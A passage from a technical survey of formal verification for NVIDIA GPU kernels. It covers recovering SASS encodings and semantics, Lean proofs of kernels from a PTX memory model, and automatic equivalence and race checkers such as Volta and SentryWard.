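3. Thread 0 loads 1 from x and reaches the undefined operation.

The no-thin-air axiom does not forbid this, because the store to y does not depend on the load from x.

Checking partial runs in PTX order is therefore unsafe, because an instruction after the undefined operation can help cause it. Continuing the analysis past the undefined operation to include the later stores can instead reject safe programs. Suppose thread 0 stores r instead of 1, where r starts at 0 and only the undefined operation can change it. If the analysis assumes the operation happened and set r to 1, then thread 0 stores 1 to y, thread 1 copies it to x, and thread 0 reads the 1 that triggers the operation. This reasoning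 is circular, because in a real run nothing would produce the first 1.

A correct test would have to include the stores that ptxas can move forward and exclude those that need the undefined operation to have already happened. This requires a precise description of the transformations ptxas may perform when it exploits undefined behaviour. Koska and colleagues don't have one, so they assume that their kernels have no undefined behaviour. This assumption is easier to defend for a plain matrix kernel, whose branches and addresses depend only on thread numbers and matrix sizes, than for a kernel whose control flow depends on values in shared or global memory.

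### Recovering the encodings

Starting the proof from SASS would avoid these problems with ptxas, but someone would first have to work out which bits represent each instruction and then define what it does. NVIDIA provides a disassembler, nvdisasm, which turns machine code into readable text, but no public assembler to do the reverse. Outsiders have been filling this gap for about a decade. *CuAsmRL* (2025), which uses machine learning to reorder SASS instructions for speed, traces these efforts back to an assembler called MaxAs. In *Decoding CUDA Binary*, Hayes, Hua and colleagues later developed a systematic method for decoding several GPU generations.

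Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, presents F2Asm, an assembler that learns encodings from existing binaries. It pairs the text of each instruction with its 128 original bits, leaving the scheduling bits aside, and looks for a rule of the form

y = φ(x)W,

where φ(x) is a 1 followed by the operand values in binary, y is the encoding and W is a matrix of bits. Addition here is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. For example, suppose that F2Asm has seen an instruction with register numbers 0, 1 and 2 in one position. If only the last two bits of φ(x) vary, the three vectors are 100, 101 and 110. Their XOR is 111, the vector for register 3, so the XOR of the three known encodings must be the encoding for register 3. The vector for register 4 has a 1 in a position where all the examples have 0. F2Asm cannot build it from them and rejects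 the instruction instead of guessing.

Gai trained F2Asm on 3,225 binaries for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. F2Asm then rebuilt each binary from its disassembled text, and all 150,308 executable code sections, about 3.4 billion bytes, matched the originals exactly. Because this test used the training binaries, new programs may contain instructions that F2Asm does not support. An encoder for Rubin supported 81.5% of the instructions in one unfamiliar library and 85.4% in another, and it rejected the rest until Gai added more examples.

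Gai also found that nvdisasm sometimes prints the same text for different machine instructions. In one synchronization instruction, for instance, it leaves out a modifier stored in bit 18. A semantics for SASS should therefore define what each 128-bit instruction encoding does, rather than what the printed text means.

Ma and He (2026), in *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression*, started from instruction descriptions that nvdisasm unpacks while it runs. They turned these into a machine-readable specification and compared their own disassembler with nvdisasm on 3.78 million instructions. The two agreed on every instruction and on every field they could compare, but the test programs used only a minority of the instruction forms:

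| Generation | Forms in the specification | Forms in the test programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 962 | 287 |
| Ada | 1,048 | 294 |
| Hopper | 1,167 | 292 |
| Blackwell | 975 | 354 |

Many of the unused forms serve graphics, which matters little for neural networks.

Neither project tested what the instructions do. Avalos and Rogers go further in *EoSS*, a paper conditionally accepted for ASPLOS 2027, by running instructions on real GPUs. They also extract specifications from NVIDIA's tools, then generate encodings and patch them into working binaries. For seven architectures from Volta to Blackwell, they report between 443 and 1,239 classes of instructions that the hardware executes. A successful run shows only that the chip accepts an encoding, but the same framework could test what each instruction computes.

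### Recovering the meaning

Suppose we know that certain bits mean "multiply R5 by R6, add R7 and write the result to R4". For a proof, we also need to know how the chip rounds, what it does with subnormal numbers and NaNs, and whether the instruction changes any other registers.

In *NVLift*, Wan, Tan and Tian worked out the meaning of 47 Turing instructions. They first guessed from similar PTX instructions and earlier reverse engineering. For example, the PTX instruction `mad` multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so the SASS instruction `IMAD R0, R7, R0, R4` should compute R7 × R0 + R4 and store it in R0. To check such a guess, they stopped a program in NVIDIA's debugger just before the instruction, set the registers to chosen values, ran the instruction and compared the result with their prediction.

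The 47 instructions made up 88.39% of the roughly 90 million instructions in the NVIDIA libraries they examined. They then used their definitions to lift eleven kernels, which means translating them from machine code into a higher-level language, here LLVM IR. Only five of the lifted kernels passed their tests. The other six tried to access invalid memory addresses.

CuLifter, which covers several generations, did much better. Zhao and colleagues lifted all 11,977 Hopper kernels in their collection to valid LLVM IR and ran the results on a CPU. Of the 3,584 kernels they could test against reference outputs, 3,452 passed. But the CPU version runs the CTAs one after another and replaces memory fences with no-ops. A kernel could pass even if it depended on a fence that was missing from the original, so these tests provide little evidence about the memory behaviour of SASS.

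Some instructions also serve purposes that their names don't suggest. Zhao and colleagues found a float16 instruction that multiplies zero by zero and adds 2⁻²². The next instruction reads the result as an integer and uses it to calculate an address. This works because 2⁻²² is a subnormal float16 number with the same bit pattern as the integer 4, the size of a float32 number in bytes. If a semantics flushed subnormals to zero, every thread would calculate the same address. A real-arithmetic model would leave the value 2⁻²² in the register, which the next instruction couldn't use as an integer. So even a proof that ignores rounding in the network would need exact bits for some address calculations.

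Wan and colleagues assumed that the compiler does not use tricks such as integer arithmetic on floating-point data. CuLifter detected more than 1.5 million places where code reads a register as a different type without converting it, and most of them were deliberate optimizations. In one such pattern, compiled code for integer division relies on the error in the hardware's approximate reciprocal, so an exact reciprocal would give wrong quotients.

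### PTX or one fixed binary

Koska and colleagues suggest modelling one fixed SASS binary to avoid the problems with PTX. According to NVIDIA's programming guide, which they cite, the hardware issues SASS instructions in order and does not run them speculatively, although memory accesses may finish out of order. The no-thin-air rule could then use dependencies visible in the instructions, because ptxas has already made all its changes and no compiler will later remove them.

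Checking partial runs could also work again, if the partial runs included memory operations that have started but not finished. In the two-thread example, if ptxas has moved the store to the front, the store appears there in the binary and the check finds the path to the undefined operation. If the store is still at the end, the chip needs the value of a to determine whether to perform the undefined operation. The store cannot begin before then, so it cannot help cause the operation.

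Such a proof would also apply to binaries edited after ptxas produced them, such as those from *CuAsmRL*. It could also use the recovered models of tensor cores directly, because nobody would have to guess which machine instruction a PTX instruction becomes.

However, the proof would depend on a semantics that outsiders had reconstructed. NVIDIA provides an official manual and a formal memory model for PTX, but neither describes how individual SASS instructions behave. A SASS model would need its own memory rules, and it would have to either include the control codes or assume they are correct. If the model were wrong about even one instruction, it could be possible to prove a faulty kernel correct.

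The work would also be harder to reuse. A PTX proof can apply to several GPU generations if ptxas is correct for each, but a SASS proof covers one binary, and recompiling the kernel can break it. New generations add instructions. In Gai's Rubin binaries, three operations that did not appear in his earlier Hopper and Blackwell collections account for 8% of all instructions. However, he found that five Blackwell targets encode their shared instructions identically, and Wan and colleagues expect most instructions to keep their core meaning across generations.

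A semantics for a few kernels would be much smaller than one for all of SASS. The eleven kernels that Wan and colleagues lifted use only about 40 distinct instructions, so a team could define and test just the ones it needs. It could then prove the main theorem about PTX and use the small SASS semantics to check the translation of each kernel. Koska and colleagues model only PTX, because most specialized languages for writing kernels are compiled to PTX before being translated to NVIDIA's machine code.

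## Proving GPU kernels correct in Lean from a model of PTX

The PTX axioms apply to a finished list of reads and writes, but proving a kernel correct requires deriving that list from the program text. Koska and colleagues formalize this derivation in Lean and use it to prove several small kernels correct, including a matrix multiplication for Hopper's tensor cores and a simple version of attention.

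### Running a thread on guessed values

The value that a thread loads can decide which branch it takes and therefore what it stores. Another thread may load that stored value and in turn store the value that the first thread loaded. We then cannot calculate either thread's run without already knowing the other's.

Koska and colleagues break the circularity by giving each thread an oracle, a function o from the natural numbers to values. Whenever the thread needs something from outside, such as the result of a load, it takes the oracle's next value, starting with o(0). These values are pure guesses. Koska and colleagues trace the technique to a 2011 formalization of C++ concurrency by Batty, Owens and colleagues.

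Once we fix the oracle, the thread runs like an ordinary sequential program. Its state is (pc, R, k), where pc is the position in the program, R maps registers to values and k counts the oracle values used so far. A load into register r, for example, changes the state to

(pc + 1, R[r ↦ o(k)], k + 1)

and records an event, "this thread read o(k) from this address". A store records a write event. Arithmetic changes only registers, and a branch changes only pc. Because branches depend on registers, a guessed value can change the number of times a loop runs.

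An execution of the kernel consists of one oracle and a finite number of steps for each thread. Most of the oracles' guesses are wrong, so the memory rules exclude most executions. An execution is consistent if one can choose a source for every byte read, a coherence order for the writes, and matching barriers and copies, so that all the rules hold at once.

For example, take two threads in one CTA:

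```
x starts at 0

Thread 0                 Thread 1
store 1 to x             wait at the barrier
wait at the barrier      r = load x
```

If thread 1's oracle supplies 7, the thread continues with r = 7, but no store writes 7 to x, so the read has no source and the execution is inconsistent. If the oracle supplies 0, the initial value is a possible source. But the barrier places the store before the load in causality order, so the Causality axiom rules that source out, leaving only r = 1. A Lean proof can treat all oracles together instead of listing the guesses one by one.

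Data races weaken these rules. If a read races with an access of the same size, the model labels the read "tainted" and restricts its value less. If accesses of different sizes race, the model drops the memory axioms for the whole execution, so a kernel proof normally begins by ruling out such races.

Koska and colleagues also leave out two PTX axioms, Fence-SC and No thin air. They omit No thin air because it would require them to prove semantic dependencies, so their model accepts values out of thin air. Without Fence-SC, the model still gives the strongest fences an order in which they synchronize, but that order need not agree with causality order. Leaving out the axioms is safe because it only adds executions to the model, and the theorem must hold for every execution the model accepts. But a true statement about PTX can't be proved in the model if it depends on either missing axiom.

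### The theorem and its two halves

A launch consists of the program, the grid of threads, the parameters and the initial contents of memory. The preconditions describe the launches that the theorem covers. They may require, for instance, that the matrix dimensions are multiples of 16 and that the output does not overlap the inputs. The postcondition describes memory at the end. An execution is complete when every thread has exited. The theorem for each kernel is:

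*For every launch that meets the preconditions, every consistent, complete execution satisfies the postcondition, and at least one such execution exists.*

The model has only a collection of events, with no single memory that changes as the program runs, so "memory at the end" needs a definition. Koska and colleagues define it by adding imaginary reads of every allocated byte of global memory after the kernel has finished. The end of the kernel synchronizes with these reads, and the usual axioms determine what they return. If a kernel stores 1 to a location once and nothing else writes there, the final read cannot return the old value, for the same reason that thread 1 could not read 0 above.

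The second half of the theorem guards against a vacuous proof, since a statement about all members of an empty set is always true. If a mistake in the barrier rules meant that no thread could ever get past a barrier, no kernel with a barrier would have a complete execution. Lean would then accept a proof that such a kernel multiplies matrices, whatever its code does.

*A Hoare Logic for GPU Kernels* (Kojima and Igarashi, 2017) defines a semantics in which a barrier succeeds only if all threads reach it together or none do. If only some threads reach it, no rule applies and the program has no final state. Kojima and Igarashi point out that their logic can therefore prove any assertion about such a program, although a real GPU may finish it with an unpredictable result. They advise checking separately that this situation cannot arise.

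Koska and colleagues instead construct a complete execution for every launch that the preconditions allow. They also give a concrete launch of each kernel that satisfies the preconditions, because the theorem would cover no launches if the preconditions contradicted each other.

Still, this guard catches only mistakes that exclude every complete execution. If the model wrongly excluded just the executions with stale reads, the correct ones would remain, and both halves of the theorem could be proved for a faulty kernel. Reviewers have to catch that kind of mistake by checking the definitions. When NVIDIA's documentation is ambiguous, Koska and colleagues choose the interpretation that allows more outcomes.

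### Barriers, asynchronous work and successive kernels

Fast kernels repeat the same barrier many times in a loop, so the model groups arrivals by giving each use of a barrier a number, called a generation. It records a thread's arrival and its return as separate events. When the whole CTA uses the barrier, a thread can return from generation g only if every other thread has arrived in generation g. A thread that has already exited is exempt if all its arrivals at that barrier belong to earlier generations. Each arrival synchronizes with each return of the same generation, so writes made before the arrival are visible after the return.

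Asynchronous copies need different treatment because they run outside the program order of the thread that starts them. The model represents the copy as a separate actor with its own reads and writes. These come after the thread's earlier instructions, but nothing orders them before its later ones until the thread waits for the copy. In the Ampere matrix kernel, the guarantee that a thread can read a slice copied by another thread comes from the chain

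copy writes → wait → barrier arrival → barrier return → read.

Without the wait, the chain breaks and the model allows the read to return old data.

Hopper GPUs add bulk copies, which a separate unit performs. These copies access memory through the async proxy, and the model labels every memory event with its proxy. To make the copied data visible to ordinary loads, the program needs either a proxy fence that covers the copied bytes or an instruction whose own rules make the data visible. For example, when a thread successfully waits on an mbarrier, a barrier object in memory that tracks the copy's completion, the copied data becomes visible to that thread's later loads.

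Hopper's matrix multiplication instruction, `wgmma`, is also asynchronous. A group of four warps starts it and can do other work before the result is ready. In the model, the result registers receive oracle values. The rules require these values to equal the matrix product plus the old accumulator only if the program has synchronized as PTX requires. If the program does not wait, the registers may contain anything, so the correctness proof fails.

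The oracle also supplies the results of warp shuffles, in which threads of a warp exchange register values directly. The model groups the participating threads into generations, as it does for barriers, and requires each thread's result to equal the value its partner contributed.

A network runs many kernels one after another. When two kernels run on the same CUDA stream, which executes launches in order, the model uses the final memory of one as the initial memory of the next. This relies on the documented behaviour that the first kernel's writes are flushed when it completes and that the driver clears outdated L1 cache lines before a dependent kernel starts. The guarantee does not cover the proxy used for tensor map descriptors. Apart from this exception, if the postcondition of one kernel implies the precondition of the next, their two theorems combine into one about the sequence.

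### Two threads and a ticket counter

The oracle is most useful when the work itself depends on what a thread reads. Some large kernels, called megakernels, distribute jobs through a shared counter. Each thread takes a ticket and does the job with that number. Koska and colleagues prove a small version with two CTAs of one thread each:

```
counter, x and y start at 0; both threads run the same code

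t = add 1 to counter atomically and return its old value
if t = 0: store 1 to x
if t = 1: store 2 to y
```

The atomic addition is `relaxed` with scope `.gpu`. The theorem is that every consistent, complete execution ends with (x, y, counter) = (1, 2, 2).

Before the memory rules apply, the oracle can return any value. Both threads might receive 0 and store to x, or both might receive 7 and do nothing. The proof excludes these cases as follows.

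1. In a complete execution both threads have exited, so each has performed exactly one addition. Nothing else writes to the counter.
2. All accesses in the kernel cover a whole 4-byte location, so there are no races between accesses of different sizes. The two additions are morally strong because each one's scope includes the other thread. They therefore do not race, and their reads are not tainted.
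3. Coherence order puts one addition's write before the other's. Call the additions A and B in that order.
4. A cannot read its own write or B's later one, by sequential consistency per location. It must read the initial 0, so it writes 1.
5. B cannot read its own write either, which leaves 0 and 1. If it read 0, A's write would lie between B's read and B's write, and the Atomicity axiom forbids that. So B reads 1 and writes 2.
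6. The tickets are therefore 0 and 1. One thread stores 1 to x, and the other stores 2 to y.
7. The end of the kernel orders all these writes before the final reads, which return 1 for x, 2 for y and 2 for the counter.

The proof works without determining which thread gets which ticket. The two jobs are independent, so the CTAs need no synchronization beyond the atomicity of the additions. If the second job read the first job's result, relaxed additions would not be enough, for the same reason that a relaxed flag does not protect data in message passing. If the scope were `.cta`, the proof would fail at step 2, since the threads are in different CTAs.

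### The proved kernels and the size of the proofs

Koska and colleagues prove seven programs correct. These have nine entry points in total, because one program consists of three kernels. The last column of the table is the number of proof lines per instruction.

| Program | Instructions | Lines of proof | Lines per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise αx + β | 18 | 1,077 | 60 |
| Scalar matrix multiplication | 42 | 1,923 | 46 |
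| Ampere tensor-core matrix multiplication | 94 | 5,418 | 58 |
| Hopper tensor-core matrix multiplication | 98 | 16,973 | 173 |
| FlashAttention | 67 | 2,045 | 31 |
| Mixture of experts, three kernels | 120 | 5,722 | 48 |
| Ticket counter | 15 | 876 | 58 |
| Total | 454 | 34,034 | 75 |

The Hopper kernel accounts for half of the proof lines, although it computes the same mathematical function as the scalar kernel. One group of four warps computes a 64 × 8 tile of the output, using two sets of buffers in shared memory. Bulk copies refill the buffers, and mbarriers track the copies. The proof has to show at each step that the data has arrived before the tensor core reads it. It also has to show that the accumulator registers are ready before the kernel uses them.

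The mathematics of attention is more complicated than a matrix product, but the FlashAttention proof has the fewest lines per instruction. This version assigns one thread to each output element and does not use tensor cores, so the threads hardly interact. It computes softmax(αQKᵀ)V, where Q, K and V are matrices, by going through the scores s₁, s₂, … one at a time. After each score it has the running maximum m and two sums,

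ℓ = Σ e^(sᵢ − m) and o = Σ e^(sᵢ − m) vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the matching entry of V. When a larger score changes m, the kernel multiplies both old sums by e^(m_old − m_new). The proof shows that the two equations hold after every score. At the end, the factor e^(−m) cancels in o/ℓ, which leaves the softmax-weighted average.

The mixture-of-experts program routes each input token to one of two small linear layers, applies that layer and combines the results, using one kernel for each stage. Its proof uses the rule for successive launches.

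The line counts exclude about 5,600 lines of lemmas that the kernels share and about 2,100 lines that the Hopper proof reuses from a simpler version. The model has 2,629 lines of definitions. At 75 lines per instruction, a 1,000-instruction kernel would need about 75,000 lines of proof, so Koska and colleagues expect larger kernels to require more automation and reusable invariants.

### What a person still has to review

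The proof for one kernel runs to 17,000 lines, which few people would write by hand, so Koska and colleagues used coding agents with GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Readers don't have to trust the models' reasoning, because Lean checks every step. The proofs contain no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They were checked with Lean 4.35.0, a later release than the one that fixed the proof-checker bugs described earlier.

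A person still has to review the specification, the preconditions, the definitions of PTX and the program that parses the kernel text, because a proof can be valid even when these are wrong. For example, a kernel that never computed the last column of a matrix product could pass if the specification left out that column. If the Lean definition of an instruction swapped two operands, proofs that used it would not describe how a real GPU behaves.

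The language models also helped to write the definitions, where Lean cannot catch this kind of error. Koska and colleagues say they carefully reviewed the PTX model, the kernels and the specifications themselves. They also ran every kernel on an H100, and all but the Hopper matrix kernel on a B200, and compared the results with a reference. Reviewing 2,629 lines of definitions is a lot of work, but the same definitions serve every kernel. The specification has to be reviewed for each new task, though importing it from PyTorch through TorchLean could reduce that work.

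### Limits of the model

The largest simplification is treating all floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. Koska and colleagues argue that whether a kernel computes the right formula does not depend on its use, whereas the acceptable rounding error does. Numerical accuracy also matters little if the formula is wrong.

However, a proof in real arithmetic can miss some bugs. If the attention kernel used m = 0 throughout instead of subtracting the maximum, it would still compute the same real function, because m cancels, and the same theorem could be proved. But in float32, a score of 100 makes e¹⁰⁰ overflow to infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. Programmers subtract the maximum to prevent this overflow.

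Real numbers also have no bit patterns, so the model cannot handle a program that treats a float as an integer, even if it only loads a value as a float32 number and stores the same 32 bits untyped. This is one obstacle to proving compiled kernels, because compilers often generate such code, as Zhao and colleagues found in machine code. All the proved kernels are hand-written. Compiled PTX would also be harder to prove because compilers inline functions and replace integer divisions with less obvious arithmetic.

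The model covers 81 instruction forms, mostly those that the proved kernels need. Of these, 66 are for scalar arithmetic, control flow and memory, 5 are for Ampere's tensor cores and copies, and 10 are for Hopper. The model defines neither `tcgen05`, the family of tensor-core instructions introduced with Blackwell GPUs, nor shared memory that spans several CTAs. A proof about a matrix kernel optimized for current NVIDIA data-centre GPUs would need at least `tcgen05`.

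The theorem also does not guarantee that every run of a kernel finishes. The existence half shows that at least one run completes, but another might loop forever, because a PTX thread may wait for another thread by loading a flag in a loop with no fixed limit until the flag changes. Koska and colleagues consider this acceptable because a timeout can detect a hanging kernel and training can restart from a checkpoint. A silent error, by contrast, could corrupt an entire training run before anyone noticed.

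The model covers kernels that run one after another on a single GPU. It excludes concurrent kernels, CPU writes to memory while a kernel runs, and communication between GPUs. Large neural networks run on many GPUs, so even proofs for all their kernels would not cover the exchange of data between devices. The model also omits non-coherent loads, and the theorems apply to real PTX only if the kernel has no undefined behaviour.

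### Earlier semantics and other ways to divide the work

Researchers have written semantics for GPU programs for more than a decade, usually with simpler rules for memory. Kojima and Igarashi adapted Hoare logic, a standard method for proving programs correct, in which {φ} P {ψ} means that if φ holds before P runs, ψ holds afterwards. They added a mask m, the set of threads that are currently active:

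{φ} m ⇒ P {ψ}.

The mask is necessary because the threads of a warp can take different branches. Kojima and Igarashi's semantics runs one branch with some threads switched off, then the other branch with the remaining threads. The logic first assumes that all threads execute each instruction together. They then prove that a program without data races gives the same result when its threads interleave in any order. Both versions use integer values, and a load returns the current contents of one shared memory, so neither version can produce a stale read.

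In *CUDA au Coq*, Ferrell, Duan and Hamlen (2019) used types in the proof assistant Coq to define how PTX programs run, so that users could prove properties of compiled PTX without trusting the compiler that produced it. They describe the system as a prototype and used it on some realistic programs. *Formalizing GPU Instruction Set Architecture in Coq* (2019) gave a Coq semantics for shaders, the programs that GPUs run to draw images. Muller and Hoffmann (2024) also used Coq in *Modeling and Analyzing Evaluation Cost of CUDA Kernels*. Their logic for a small subset of CUDA can prove limits on a kernel's resource use, such as the number of memory accesses.

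Programmers can also write a kernel in a language designed for proofs instead of verifying an existing one. *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) does this within F*, a programming language with a built-in proof system. Each thread has a specification of the memory that the thread owns. In a simple matrix multiplication, all threads may read the inputs, but each output element belongs to exactly one thread, which excludes data races. Kuiper then generates CUDA code. Martínez and colleagues verified an optimized matrix multiplication that uses tensor cores, and they report speeds competitive with NVIDIA's own library. But the proof assumes that the compilers below CUDA are correct, and it ignores floating-point error. Since CUDA has no official semantics, Martínez and colleagues call their model a best effort.

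Real arithmetic is not the only option. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, compare a CUDA kernel with its PyTorch original over float32 values. They treat the exponential as an unknown function that is the same on both sides. Consequently, they cannot replace

eˣ / (1 + eˣ) by 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

although the two are equal for real numbers. That is the right result for float32, because at x = 100 the left side gives NaN and the right side gives 1. The price is an extra assumption that the reference and the kernel really do use the same exponential, which may be false if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU. Browne and colleagues also simplify concurrency. They translate a small subset of CUDA into a sequential program, assuming that it has no data races, and use a separate tool, VerCors, to check for races.

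*LARK* keeps real arithmetic but proves in Lean that a kernel has no races. It divides the kernel into phases separated by barriers. Lean must check that no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes in the same phase. The order of the threads within a phase then makes no difference, so the model can run them one after another. The general argument for this step is well known but not proved in Lean, so it is part of the trusted base. By contrast, the ticket proof of Koska and colleagues works directly from the memory axioms. *LARK* would reject the ticket kernel because it uses atomics, and it would also reject the asynchronous copies in their Ampere and Hopper kernels.

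Within those limits, *LARK* proves some things that Koska and colleagues assume or leave open. Its theorem guarantees that the kernel terminates and never makes a misaligned vector access, but does not rule out accesses outside allocated memory. The proofs are largely automatic. Opus 5.5 proved all five fused kernels in one benchmark, including FlashAttention, using an average of 107 million input tokens per kernel. GLM 5.3 proved ten of twelve simpler PTX kernels.

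The race check can find bugs that tests miss. In one matrix kernel, the threads fill a buffer in shared memory, multiply its contents and fill it again. If the programmer leaves out the barrier before the refill, a thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel can pass every test on a GPU where the reads happen to finish first, but the Lean check fails and identifies two threads that access the same location.

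The check can also be too strict. *LARK* verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used libraries and rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel from llm.c, because one thread reads an output element while another writes it. The kernel discards the value it reads, so the race does not affect the result. Koska and colleagues' model would taint that read, but a proof could still succeed because nothing depends on its value.

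## Automatic checkers for production GPU kernels: Volta and SentryWard

The Lean proofs of Koska and colleagues took about 75 lines per instruction, which is a lot of work for a library whose kernels keep changing. Automatic checkers need no hand-written proof. Given a kernel and its launch settings, they usually return a verdict within seconds or minutes. But they accept fewer kinds of kernel, and the checkers that compare results treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers.

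### Checking two threads instead of thousands

Early tools mainly checked for data races. GPUVerify, which Betts, Chong and colleagues presented in 2012, relies on the fact that a race always involves two threads. It considers two different threads, with unknown numbers s and t, running the code between two consecutive barriers. It records the addresses that thread s reads or writes and uses a solver to check whether thread t can access any of them, with at least one of the two accesses being a write. If the solver proves this impossible for any two different values of s and t, no two threads in the block can race, whether the block has 64 threads or 1,024.

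Such a tool doesn't follow what all the other threads do, so it often has to treat a value loaded from shared memory as unknown. This can cause false alarms. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, give an example that defeats FaialAA, a newer race checker:

```
M[tid] = tid
x = M[tid]
M[x] = ...
```

Here x equals `tid`, the thread's own number, so every thread writes only to its own element. FaialAA does not track the value of x, so it reports a race that cannot happen.

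Methods that split a kernel at its barriers also assume that each barrier synchronizes the whole CTA. This assumption fails for many machine-learning kernels, because many tensor-core instructions synchronize only one warp. Even a kernel without races may compute the wrong formula.

### Volta: turning a kernel into a formula

Volta, the tool that Driscoll and colleagues built, checks whether an optimized kernel computes the same function as a simple reference kernel. It runs both symbolically, which means that the inputs are symbols such as x₀ and x₁ and each register holds a formula. For example, this is a simple softmax of two inputs:

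```
Thread 0                       Thread 1
buf[0] = exp(x0)               buf[1] = exp(x1)
wait at the barrier            wait at the barrier
sum = buf[0] + buf[1]          sum = buf[0] + buf[1]
y[0] = buf[0] / sum            y[1] = buf[1] / sum
```

Volta runs thread 0 up to the barrier and then thread 1. When thread 0 later loads `buf[1]`, Volta substitutes the formula that thread 1 stored there. This eliminates the shared buffer and leaves a formula in the inputs alone,

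y₀ = e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁).

The softmax in FlashAttention subtracts the maximum m from each input, so its formula is

y₀ = e^(x₀ − m) / (e^(x₀ − m) + e^(x₁ − m)).

The kernels are equivalent if the two formulas agree for all real inputs, and likewise for y₁.

Volta executes the threads in only one order, but a GPU may use another. Volta therefore records, for each memory location, which threads have read or written it and which threads have not synchronized with them since. Without the barrier, thread 0 would read `buf[1]` before synchronizing with the thread that writes it, and Volta would report a race. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if one order finishes without a race, every order finishes with the same formulas. They checked the key lemma in the proof assistant Agda. They also prove that every race Volta reports can occur under some schedule.

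To compare formulas, Volta rewrites them in a standard form. The main theorem concerns sums of the form

p₁e^h₁ + p₂e^h₂ + … + pₙe^hₙ,

where the p's and h's are polynomials in the inputs and the h's are all different and have no constant term. Such a sum is zero for every input only if every p is zero. With a single input x, this follows from how fast the terms grow. As x increases, one of the exponentials outgrows all the others. Dividing the sum by it leaves its own polynomial plus terms that shrink to zero. The polynomial must then shrink to zero as well, and only the zero polynomial does that. Removing this term and repeating the argument deals with the rest. Two such sums are therefore equal exactly when their coefficients match.

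Volta needed a specialized method because the general-purpose solver Z3 failed on FlashAttention. For each of three versions of the kernel, Z3 could not decide whether a single output element was correct. With the rule eˣeʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ added, it ran for more than five minutes and still could not decide. Volta took about 6.4 seconds for the first element. When it checked the whole output, it typically took 0.09 seconds per element because it reuses earlier results.

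### Which kernels Volta accepts

Volta accepts only kernels that Driscoll and colleagues call structured CTAs and rejects all others. The number of threads and the tensor sizes must be fixed, and a thread's number must determine every branch it takes and every address it accesses, regardless of the values in the tensors. Each thread's program therefore unrolls into a plain list of instructions. Causal masking, which stops a token from attending to later tokens, is allowed because it depends only on positions. Volta rejects kernels that select the k largest scores, as mixture-of-experts models do to choose experts, because the program compares values to decide what to do next.

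Within this class, Volta is sound, meaning that two kernels it reports as equal give the same real-valued results for every input and schedule. It is also complete, meaning that two kernels it reports as different give different results for some real input. The completeness proof covers addition, multiplication and exponentials, but not nested exponentials. Volta also handles maxima, which the proof does not formally cover.

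Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on kernels from three kinds of sources:

- From human programmers, Volta verified matrix multiplications and several versions of attention. It also verified four of the seven summation kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. It rejected the other three for data races, because they rely on threads of a warp running in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.
- From language models, it verified three matrix multiplications and a convolution that runs at 179.9% of PyTorch's speed.
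- From the compiler TileLang, it verified matrix multiplications with three tile sizes.

Each check took less than three minutes. Volta also found a bug that tests missed, in which 64 threads read from an array of 48 elements. The extra reads returned zero on all the GPUs that Driscoll and colleagues tried, but a future GPU might behave differently. NVIDIA's checking tool did not always report these reads.

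However, these checks covered only the first CTA of each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. They could therefore miss a mistake that affects only the last CTA, for example where a matrix ends in the middle of a tile. Volta also did not support asynchronous copies or the newer tensor-core instructions, which fast kernels on current GPUs depend on.

### Volta and kernels written by AI

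Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, measured how much performance this restriction costs. They had GPT-6 Astra translate kernels from Triton, a Python-based kernel language, directly into PTX. In one setting, the model's code only had to pass numerical tests. In the other, Volta also had to prove it equivalent to the Triton version, so the model had to avoid instructions that Volta did not support. These are the speeds on a B200, relative to Triton's own compiler:

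| Kernel | Proved with the original Volta | Only tested |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix-vector product | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| FlashAttention | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Convolution | 0.77 | 1.35 |

Costa and colleagues then extended Volta to cover asynchronous copies, the Hopper and Blackwell tensor-core instructions, registers that hold several small numbers, and more kinds of barrier. The extended tool treats a copy as unfinished until the right barrier instruction runs, and reports an error if another operation makes a conflicting access to the same memory before then. It verified the model's unrestricted code for ten of twelve common kernels and six of ten kernels from recent papers.

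Volta still did not support three kinds of code. The first is code with atomic operations, in which threads update the same location in an unpredictable order, so Volta would have to consider every order. The second is code whose control flow depends on the input. The third is code that manipulates the bits of floating-point numbers, which the real-number model of Koska and colleagues cannot handle either. For instance, code written by GPT-6 Astra sometimes found the maximum of several floats by rearranging their bits and comparing them as integers.

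The extension also weakened the guarantee. Volta's trusted base grew from 42,000 to 60,000 lines of code, and Costa and colleagues do not claim that the new parts are sound or complete. A "verified" result for a Blackwell kernel therefore also depends on code that no theorem covers.

### A barrier that can open too early

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of asynchronous kernels. The accompanying tool, also called SentryWard, targets kernels in which different warps do different jobs. A producer warp starts copies of matrix tiles into shared memory, and a consumer warp starts tensor-core multiplications on them. The copies and multiplications continue in the background while the warps that started them go on to later instructions.

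The warps coordinate through mbarriers, the barrier objects that track copies on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. An mbarrier has two counters, one for pending arrivals and one for pending data. An arrival lowers the first counter. Announcing a copy raises the second, and completing the copy lowers it. When both counters are zero, the current round, or phase, is complete. The mbarrier then releases the threads waiting for that phase and resets its counters for the next one.

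Since the second counter can go up as well as down, it can reach zero too soon. Suppose the producer loads two tiles, A and B, of 8,192 elements each, and announces them separately. PTX counts bytes, but Wu and colleagues use elements to keep the example simple:

```
counters: (arrivals expected, elements expected)

Copy A finishes late               Copy A finishes early

start                (1, 0)        start                (1, 0)
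arrive, announce A   (0, 8192)     arrive, announce A   (0, 8192)
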